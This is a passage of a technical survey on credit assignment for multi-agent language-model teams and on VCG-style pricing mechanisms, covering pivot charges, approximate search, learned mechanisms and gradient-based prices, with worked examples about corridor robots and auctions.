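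This saves a lot of time if scoring is slow, for example because a robot has to carry out the plan. It saves much less if scoring only means checking a number, because the agents still have to write the continuations, and in a chain the amount of text they write also grows with the square of the chain's length.

Deshmukh and colleagues compared the methods in artificial games where each agent has four actions and all methods can observe the same number of rewards. With ten agents, the average regret, a measure of lost reward, was 0.102 for COSAC, 0.125 for the shared reward and 0.273 for C3. C3 used many of its rewards on reruns, which left fewer for updating the policies. These games suit COSAC because a table of 40 numbers covers all the agents' actions. For free text, COSAC has to group messages by similarity, and its reward model treats all the messages in a group alike.

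The additive model has the same weakness as additive factorisation. In a game that rewards two agents for choosing numbers that are both odd or both even, neither number is good or bad on its own. COSAC's regret in this game was 0.144, higher than the 0.104 with the shared reward. Adding a term for each pair of actions lowered COSAC's regret to 0.084.

The version for writing code also uses pairwise terms. Over training, a team of four language models lost 61% less reward with COSAC than with the shared reward. One of the ten tasks accounted for most of this reduction, which was 24% without that task.

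### A critic that covers every coalition

Language-model agents can also work in parallel, with a router that picks one of their answers. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, by Elai Ben-Gal and Yunjin Tong, studies how to credit agents when only the chosen answer receives a reward. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that if agents interact, giving each agent one fixed number cannot produce sums that match the value of every coalition, so an agent's contribution has to depend on the coalition $S$ it joins. Evaluating all $2^K$ coalitions of $K$ agents separately would take too many runs.

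Their alternative is to train one critic for all coalitions. For each ordinary run, the algorithm picks a random coalition, hides the outputs of everyone outside it and trains the critic to predict the team's reward from what remains. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the prediction $\hat q(S)$ converges to the average reward given the outputs of the agents in $S$. The missing agents still take part in this average, with their outputs varying as their policies dictate. Agent $i$'s estimated contribution to a coalition $S$ that it does not belong to is then

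$$\hat\Delta_{i \mid S} = G - \hat q(S),$$

where $G$ is the reward the team actually received. This takes no additional runs, though Ben-Gal and Tong give no bound on how much data the critic needs to be accurate for all $2^K$ coalitions.

An inaccurate critic does not bias training, because its prediction does not depend on agent $i$'s output. Suppose that, given the other agents' outputs, the average reward is 0.7, but the critic predicts 0.5. An answer that leads to an average reward of 0.8 then gets a credit of 0.3 instead of 0.1. Every other answer agent $i$ could have given also gets 0.2 too much, so the expected update stays the same, as with any baseline that does not depend on the agent's own action. As a measure of contribution, however, 0.3 is three times the correct value, and averaging over more runs would not fix the error.

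The guarantee fails if a second prediction replaces $G$, giving $\hat q(S \cup \{i\}) - \hat q(S)$. The first term depends on agent $i$'s output, so errors in it can reward the wrong answers, as they can in COMA.

With a router, one can also estimate the effect of removing an agent without new runs, by recalculating how likely the router would be to pick each remaining answer. But the data include a reward only for the answer the router picked. An unbiased estimate of the removal contribution has to correct for this by giving more weight to rewards for rarely picked answers, which adds noise. In Ben-Gal and Tong's tests on school mathematics problems, updates based on this estimate were 1.9 times as noisy as those based on the shared reward early in training, and 15 times as noisy later, when the router had strong preferences. Dropping part of the correction made the updates less noisy than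 with the shared reward. The expected update remained correct, but the signal was no longer an unbiased estimate of the agent's contribution.

Individual credit helped more in larger teams. With three agents, it did not improve training over the shared reward. With nine agents, Ben-Gal and Tong trained identical copies of the same agents on the removal estimate and on the shared reward. The copies trained on the removal estimate did better in 24 of 30 comparisons, and their best learning rate was twice as high. Before training, updates for one of the roles were 0.41 times as noisy with the removal estimate as with the shared reward in a team of three, and 0.09 times as noisy in a team of nine. The router in the nine-agent test picked answers at random and the agents did not read one another's work, so the test does not show how well the removal estimate works when the router has strong preferences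 or the agents interact.

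## What happens to prices when the marginal cost is only approximate?

A training signal can contain large errors and do no harm, as long as the errors don't depend on the agent's own action. Prices need to be more accurate, because the agents that pay them may have goals of their own, and an agent that can lower its bill with a false report has a reason to make one. Even an error that an agent can't influence changes how much it pays and can change whether taking part is worthwhile.

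### Charging learning agents for harm

Ng and colleagues propose such prices for learning agents that each pursue their own reward. These agents can end up in a tragedy of the commons, where each gains by using a shared resource while the others bear most of the harm. A regulator could tax that harm but would first have to know its size. Ng and colleagues' protocol has the agents supply this information.

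At each step $t$, agent $i$ submits a valuation $v_{t,i}(a)$, which gives the worth of every joint action $a$ to that agent. The mechanism carries out the joint action $a^*_t$ with the highest total valuation and charges each agent its pivot charge:

$$p_{t,i} = \max_{a} \sum_{j \neq i} v_{t,j}(a) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_{t,j}(a^*_t).$$

The agent keeps its reward minus this charge. It must take care over what it submits, because today's joint action affects both its later rewards and its later charges. Ng and colleagues define the right valuation by a recursion:

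$$q_{t,i}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_{t,i} + q_{t+1,i}(h', a^*_{t+1})\big], \qquad c_{t,i}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[p_{t+1,i} + c_{t+1,i}(h', a^*_{t+1})\big],$$

$$v_{t,i} = q_{t,i} - c_{t,i}.$$

Here $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the history one step later. The agent adds up the rewards it expects, assuming the mechanism keeps picking the joint actions, and subtracts the charges it expects from the next step onward. Both sums stop at the agent's planning horizon.

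In one of their examples, a factory makes one unit in each of two steps. Agents 1 and 2 value a unit at 100 and 80. Agent 3 arrives in time for the second step and values a unit at 60. If agent 2 gets the first unit, agent 1 can still get the second, but it has to outbid agent 3 and pay 60. Waiting is therefore worth $100 - 60 = 40$ to agent 1 and, by the same reasoning, $80 - 60 = 20$ to agent 2. If agent 1 goes first, it pays the $80 - 20 = 60$ that agent 2 loses by waiting. Each pays 60 in either order, which is correct because if either were absent, agent 3 would get a unit it values at 60.

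If the agents left future charges out of their valuations, waiting would appear to cost nothing. Whoever went first would pay nothing, and the other would still pay 60. Both would then have a reason to understate the value of waiting.

Ng and colleagues prove, working backwards from the last step, that submitting its true valuation is an agent's best choice if all the others do the same. This is weaker than VCG's guarantee for a single decision, where truthful reporting is best whatever the others report. The agents also have to make consistent assumptions about one another. Suppose a treasure is worth 100 to one agent and 90 to another, and only one of them can fetch it. If the first agent subtracts the 90 it expects to pay and the second subtracts nothing, they report 10 and 90. The treasure then goes to the second agent, which values it less, and that agent pays 10.

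The proof assumes that the agents know the environment completely and can compute the recursion. With eight agents and twenty actions each, one valuation contains 25.6 billion numbers, and the recursion needs valuations and charges for every history that might follow. Ng and colleagues suggest that agents learn a model of the environment and estimate their valuations by sampling possible futures. The reports, the chosen joint action and the charges would then be approximate.

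### Enforcement, collusion and ownership

Ng and colleagues name enforcement as a key limitation, because the mechanism has to control which joint action is taken and collect the payments. A platform built for this purpose could do both, but nothing makes powerful agents outside the platform submit to it. The protocol also offers little protection if one agent's valuations are far larger than everyone else's, because the joint action with the highest total valuation is then the one that agent prefers.

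Agents can also learn to keep the charges down together. Ng and colleagues simulated two refineries that buy 15,000 pollution permits in five second-price auctions. When each refinery bid the full immediate value of each lot, they paid \$11.2 million in total, or about \$750 per permit. When each used reinforcement learning to maximise its own profit, the price settled at \$100. When they learned to maximise their joint profit, it fell to zero, although they never communicated. The cap still limited pollution, and the value of the fuel they produced barely changed. But the price no longer reflected what one refinery's permits cost the other. In a single second-price auction, a bidder acting alone does best by bidding honestly, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a series of auctions or to bidders that act together.

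A correct pivot charge may also seem unfair, because it ignores who owned what beforehand. Suppose a seller values an item at 60 and a buyer values it at 100. The buyer gets the item and pays 60 to the mechanism, while the seller gets no compensation. Ng and colleagues show that this can be fixed by requiring that nobody pays anything if there is no trade. The buyer then still pays 60 but the seller receives 100, so someone has to subsidise the remaining 40.

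### When the search for the joint action falls short

An approximate mechanism may fail to find the best joint action for all agents, or the best outcome without agent $i$. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) shows why only the first failure gives agents a reason to lie.

Let $w_j$ be the valuation that agent $j$ reports and $o$ the outcome that the mechanism picks. VCG payments have the form

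$$p_i = h_i(w_{-i}) - \sum_{j \neq i} w_j(o),$$

where $h_i$ may be any function of the other agents' reports. In the pivot charge, it is the best total the others could reach without agent $i$. The agent can't affect $h_i$, so it wants the mechanism to maximise its own true value plus the others' reported values. Honest reporting achieves this if the mechanism always finds the outcome with the highest reported total. If the search sometimes misses that outcome, the agent may gain by steering it with a false report.

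This can happen in the corridors. Suppose again that a minute costs the three robots 3, 2 and 1 units of money, and call them urgent, ordinary and patient. The mechanism uses a search that takes little compute. The search starts with every robot on B and considers each robot once, beginning with the patient one. It moves a robot to A if this lowers the total reported cost.

With honest reports, the patient robot moves to A. The ordinary robot stays on B, because joining A would save it 1 unit and cost the patient robot 1. The urgent robot then moves to A as well, because moving saves it 1.5 units and costs the patient robot only 1. The total cost is 13 units, compared with 10.5 if the urgent robot had A to itself.

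Now suppose the patient robot claims that its time is worth nothing. The search leaves it on B and moves the ordinary robot to A. The urgent robot stays on B, because joining the ordinary robot on A would save it 1.5 units but cost the ordinary robot 2. The true total falls to 12. Without the patient robot, the other two could have a combined cost of 8 units, so its charge is their actual cost minus 8.

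| Patient robot's report | Robots on A | Others' cost | Its charge | Its own travel cost | Charge plus travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit per minute (true) | Urgent, patient | 11 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 units per minute (false) | Ordinary | 9.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The lie saves the patient robot 1 unit and lowers the total by the same amount. A second pass of the search would have found the optimum and removed the reason to lie in this case, but larger problems can't be fixed so easily.

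Even if agents lie only to help the search, several lies at once can make the outcome worse, because each agent has to guess what the others will report. Nisan and Ronen illustrate this with a faulty auction that gives an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at \$2 million, Bob at \$1.7 million and Carol at \$1 million. If they are all honest, Bob wins. Alice therefore wants to bid just below Bob, Bob then wants to bid below Alice, and eventually even Carol may win.

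### Exact search over fewer outcomes

A designer can keep agents honest by restricting the allowed outcomes to a set small enough to search exactly. The designer fixes this set before any agent reports, and the mechanism always chooses the best outcome in it. Nisan and Ronen prove that honest reporting is then the best choice again, because this is an ordinary VCG mechanism with fewer outcomes.

For the thirty robots with two corridors, the designer could form six groups of five and send each group through a single corridor. This leaves $2^6 = 64$ joint actions instead of 1.07 billion. If the robots are identical, the best of the 64 puts two groups on A and takes 590 minutes in total, compared with the optimum of 585. The loss can be larger if the robots differ, because one urgent robot can't use corridor A without the other four in its group.

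Nisan and Ronen prove that in auctions of several items, apart from exceptional cases such as ties, VCG payments keep bidders honest only if the algorithm exactly maximises the total value over some fixed set of allocations. If that set leaves out any allocation, then in some situations the only bidder who wants an item doesn't get it. Common shortcuts, such as handing out items greedily, would probably not make that mistake, so VCG payments can't keep bidders honest when those shortcuts are used.

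The result is worse for a class of problems in which the mechanism buys services at minimum cost, such as sending data through privately owned links. An honest mechanism with VCG payments is then either optimal or, for some reports, arbitrarily far from optimal. Suppose it picks a set of links that isn't the cheapest, and the costs of all the links outside the cheapest set then rise, one owner at a time. If the mechanism switched to the cheapest set, the owner whose cost had just risen could have gained earlier by exaggerating its cost. An honest mechanism must therefore keep picking a set other than the cheapest, however expensive that becomes. This argument works only if costs have no upper limit. Nisan and Ronen also leave open whether their result for auctions holds when valuations are bounded or the algorithm makes random choices.

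A randomised mechanism can stay truthful without always picking the best outcome. Ng and colleagues describe a version of VCG that, for valuations between 0 and 1, picks outcome $o$ with probability proportional to $\exp\big(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_i w_i(o)\big)$ and adjusts the charges to match. It stays truthful because it exactly maximises a different objective, the expected total valuation plus a bonus for randomness. The randomness is meant to protect the privacy of the reports, but it doesn't make the calculation easier, because the exact probabilities and charges contain sums over every outcome.

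Nisan and Ronen's own remedy is a "second chance" mechanism, which keeps the imperfect search instead of restricting the outcomes. Along with its true valuation, each agent may submit an appeal, which suggests other reports to try as input to the search. The patient robot could state its true rate of 1 unit per minute and suggest a run with a rate of 0. If that run finds a better outcome, the robot gets the benefit of lying while still reporting its true rate. This gives agents a strong reason to be honest, but honesty is not guaranteed to be best, since an agent might know of a useful lie that its appeal fails to test.

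### When the search without the agent falls short

An error in $h_i$, the mechanism's value for the best outcome without agent $i$, makes the agent's charge wrong. Honesty is still the agent's best choice, because its report can't change $h_i$.

In the original corridor example with equally urgent robots, the two robots on B spend a total of 5 minutes at the optimum. The charge for the robot on A depends on how well the mechanism rearranges those two when the robot on A is removed.

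| Arrangement found without the robot on A | Others' total | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| One on A, one on B (the best) | 3.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Both on A | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Both on B | 5 minutes | 0 |

If the search returns an arrangement the other agents could carry out, along with its correct cost, any error makes the charge too low. A learned model's prediction can make the charge too low or too high, and a charge that is too high may drive away agents that should take part.

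A charge that is too low has the opposite effect. Suppose the trip is worth as much to the robot as 2.2 minutes of its time, but its presence adds 2.5 minutes to the total, so it should stay at home. With the correct charge, it does, because 1 minute of travel plus a charge of 1.5 minutes exceeds the trip's value. If the charge is only 1 minute, the sum is 2 minutes, so the robot goes and the group loses a net 0.3 minutes.

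The condition that $h_i$ ignores agent $i$'s report is easy to break. Starting the second search from the joint action already chosen would save time but break the condition, because that joint action depends on what the agent reported. Using a model trained on data that the agent's past reports helped to select would cause the same problem. In both cases the agent may be able to lower its charge by lying, even if the joint action is optimal.

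### Learning the charges from experience

So far we have assumed that the outcome of each joint action is known. If the mechanism has to learn these outcomes, it has a problem that ordinary reinforcement learning does not. The charge for agent $i$ depends on the best policy for everyone else, which is never carried out because agent $i$ is present. A learner that improves by trial and error gathers data mostly on policies that look good for the whole group. Once it has settled on sending robot 1 through corridor A, it gathers little data from days when another robot has A to itself, and it needs that data to calculate robot 1's charge.

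Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, solve this for a seller who allocates scarce goods among $n$ agents in repeated episodes of $H$ steps. The charge for a whole episode has the same form as before:

$$p_i = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(R_{-i}) - V^{\pi^*}(R_{-i}).$$

$R_{-i}$ is the sum of all rewards, including the seller's, except agent $i$'s, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy for everybody. The algorithm first explores for $K$ episodes, going wherever its model is most uncertain. It records the rewards during these episodes but ignores them when choosing actions. From then on, it uses the data to estimate $\pi^*$ and the two terms of each agent's charge.

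The exploration episodes can each lose up to a fixed amount. Afterwards, the loss per episode is of order $1/\sqrt K$, so the total loss over $T$ episodes is of order

$$K + \frac{T}{\sqrt K},$$

which is smallest when $K$ is of order $T^{2/3}$. The total is then also of order $T^{2/3}$, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can reach $T^{1/2}$. Ignoring constants, the average loss after a million episodes is 1% instead of 0.1%, and halving it takes eight times as many episodes instead of four. Lyu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on $T^{2/3}$ if it must do well on the total welfare, the agents' payoffs and the seller's payoff at once. The slower learning is therefore the price of learning the charges as well as the policy.

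The algorithm's pricing errors can be made to favour either the seller or the agents. Using a high estimate for the first term and a low one for the second tends to make the charges too high, which benefits the seller. The reverse benefits the agents. Neither choice affects total welfare, because the charges only move money between the agents and the seller. Agents can still gain by lying during learning, but their total gain grows more slowly than $T$. If the algorithm uses only the exploration data, agents can't influence which data it collects, because exploration ignores their rewards. Adding later data can reduce the welfare loss, but those data come from policies that depend on the agents' reports.

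The number of agents adds surprisingly little to the amount of data. One exploration phase serves all the charges, and the bound on the lost welfare is of order

$$\big(nH + d^{3/2}H^3\big)\,T^{2/3},$$

apart from logarithms. (The theorem prints the power of $d$ as 2/3, but the proof derives 3/2.) Here $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and an action, and the method assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. The number of joint actions does not appear in the bound, but it can enter through $d$. With 100 states, eight agents and twenty actions each, a separate feature for every combination would make $d$ equal to 2.56 trillion. The planning step also takes a maximum over all available actions, once for the whole group and once without each agent.

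This result also may not carry over to teams of learning agents. Only the seller acts in this model, so removing an agent means ignoring its reward. A robot that chooses its own route affects the others, so pricing its presence would require data from days when it was actually absent or at least out of the way.

An operator that can't experiment may have to rely on past records. In *Pessimism meets VCG*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022) learn the mechanism from $K$ recorded episodes without new interaction. If the records cover the optimal policy well enough and the learned functions can represent the values, the error shrinks as $K^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data. However, no algorithm can make up for missing records. For example, if the operator always gave one agent priority, the records may contain little about how well the others could do without it.

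Both methods assume that each episode starts afresh. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) covers a market that never resets. After each change of policy, the paper's algorithm must wait for the market to settle before it can measure anything. A dishonest bidder could also push the market into a bad state that takes a long time to recover from. The algorithm therefore changes its policy less and less often, begins each new period with a waiting phase, and uses only policies that keep trying every allocation. With high probability, the average loss falls to an arbitrarily small level, though not to zero. This guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the market can move from any state to any other in one step with at least some fixed probability.

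Leon and Etesami's model also shows how quickly the allocations multiply. Suppose there are eight bidders and ten items.

| What the seller allocates | Possible allocations |
|---|---|
| One item | 9 |
| Ten identical items | 43,758 |
| Ten different items | 3.49 billion |

The algorithm works with the long-run frequency of every combination of state, allocation and next state. With 100 states, that is 90,000 frequencies for one item and about 35 trillion for ten different items. Learning removes the need to know the environment in advance but does not reduce the number of joint choices.

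### Do gradients give the same prices cheaply?

Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, uses derivatives instead of searching over joint actions. A planner knows the system loss $L(x_1,\dots,x_N)$, where $x_i$ is agent $i$'s continuous action, and each agent has a private cost $C_i(x_i)$. The planner sends agent $i$ the price $-\partial L/\partial x_i$. The agent subtracts its own marginal cost, then raises $x_i$ if the result is positive and lowers it if negative. At the end, the planner gives agent $i$ a transfer of $-L + h_i(x_{-i})$, where $h_i$ may depend only on the others' actions.

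Backpropagation, which computes gradients in neural networks, yields all $N$ prices in about the time it takes to evaluate the loss. In Grassi's tests, the time per round grew almost linearly up to ten million agents. When the loss depends on the sum of the agents' actions, the number of rounds also grows with $N$, so the total work grows roughly as $N^2$, which is still far slower than exponential growth. The planner doesn't need to know the private costs. If the total of $L$ and all the private costs is smooth and strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, the only equilibrium is the global optimum.

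But most of the reduction in computation comes from assuming continuous actions and convexity. The problems that made pivot charges intractable had neither, so Grassi's guarantees don't cover them. In the corridor example, we can make the actions continuous by letting each robot choose its probability of taking A. If all three robots start with the same probability and follow the gradient, they stop at 3/8 because every derivative is zero there, but the average total is 6.66 minutes instead of 6. In Grassi's test without convexity, the agents ended with a loss 62% above the lowest possible, although this was 45% better than without the prices.

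Honesty is also a weaker property here than in VCG, because the agents report nothing and each one's best action depends on what the others do. Grassi does not analyse agents that manipulate the adjustment process, for example by stopping early so that others do more of the work.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the derivative differs from the charge for presence, as Grassi's assembly-line example shows. Two agents have to produce a total of $Y$, and the loss is $(x_1 + x_2 - Y)^2$. Agent 1 has a private cost of $\lambda x_1^2$, and agent 2 has none. At the optimum, agent 2 produces everything and the loss is zero. Both prices are also zero, because a tiny change in either action has no first-order effect on the loss.

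If $Y = 10$, $\lambda = 1$ and agent 2 is removed, the best agent 1 can do is produce 5, which leaves a loss of 25 and adds a production cost of 25. Agent 2's presence therefore reduces the total by 50 and agent 1's reduces it by nothing, although their prices are the same. Each agent can correctly tell from its price whether to produce a little more or less, but not what would happen if it were removed.

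Grassi notes that VCG is the special case in which $h_i$ is the pivot term. Calculating that term takes another optimisation for each agent. These extra optimisations are manageable when the loss is convex, but they remove the advantage of keeping costs private. If the planner ran the assembly line without agent 2, it would observe the loss of 25 but not agent 1's cost of 25. To price agent 2's presence, the planner would have to ask agent 1 for its cost, and agent 1 might lie.

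*Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* gives an exact link between the two kinds of price for agents that share a resource and have smooth, strongly convex costs. *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (2013) proves that the VCG payment is the integral of the market-clearing price as the agent's allocation rises from zero to its final amount, with the others adjusting along the way. Suppose the price would be 1 if the agent took nothing and rises by 1 for each unit it takes. An agent that takes 4 units faces a final price of 5. Charging this price for every unit gives 20, but the VCG payment is

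$$\int_0^4 (1+x)\,dx = 12.$$

An agent that pays the final price on every unit has a reason to understate its demand. If its 4 units raise the price only from 4.9 to 5, it pays 20 instead of its marginal cost of 19.8, so it has little to gain by understating. The final price is a good substitute for marginal cost when each agent is too small to move the price, just as the toll and the pivot charge converge in a large population of robots.

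*Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency* (2026) describes the same choice for distributed optimisation. Shadow prices, which give the marginal value of a constrained resource, require only one optimisation but don't ensure that truthful reporting is each agent's best strategy. VCG ensures this but takes much longer to solve. The paper argues that agents in complex tasks would find it hard to profit from false reports. That is plausible for many small agents with little information about one another, but an agent that takes a large share of the resource can see its own effect on the price.
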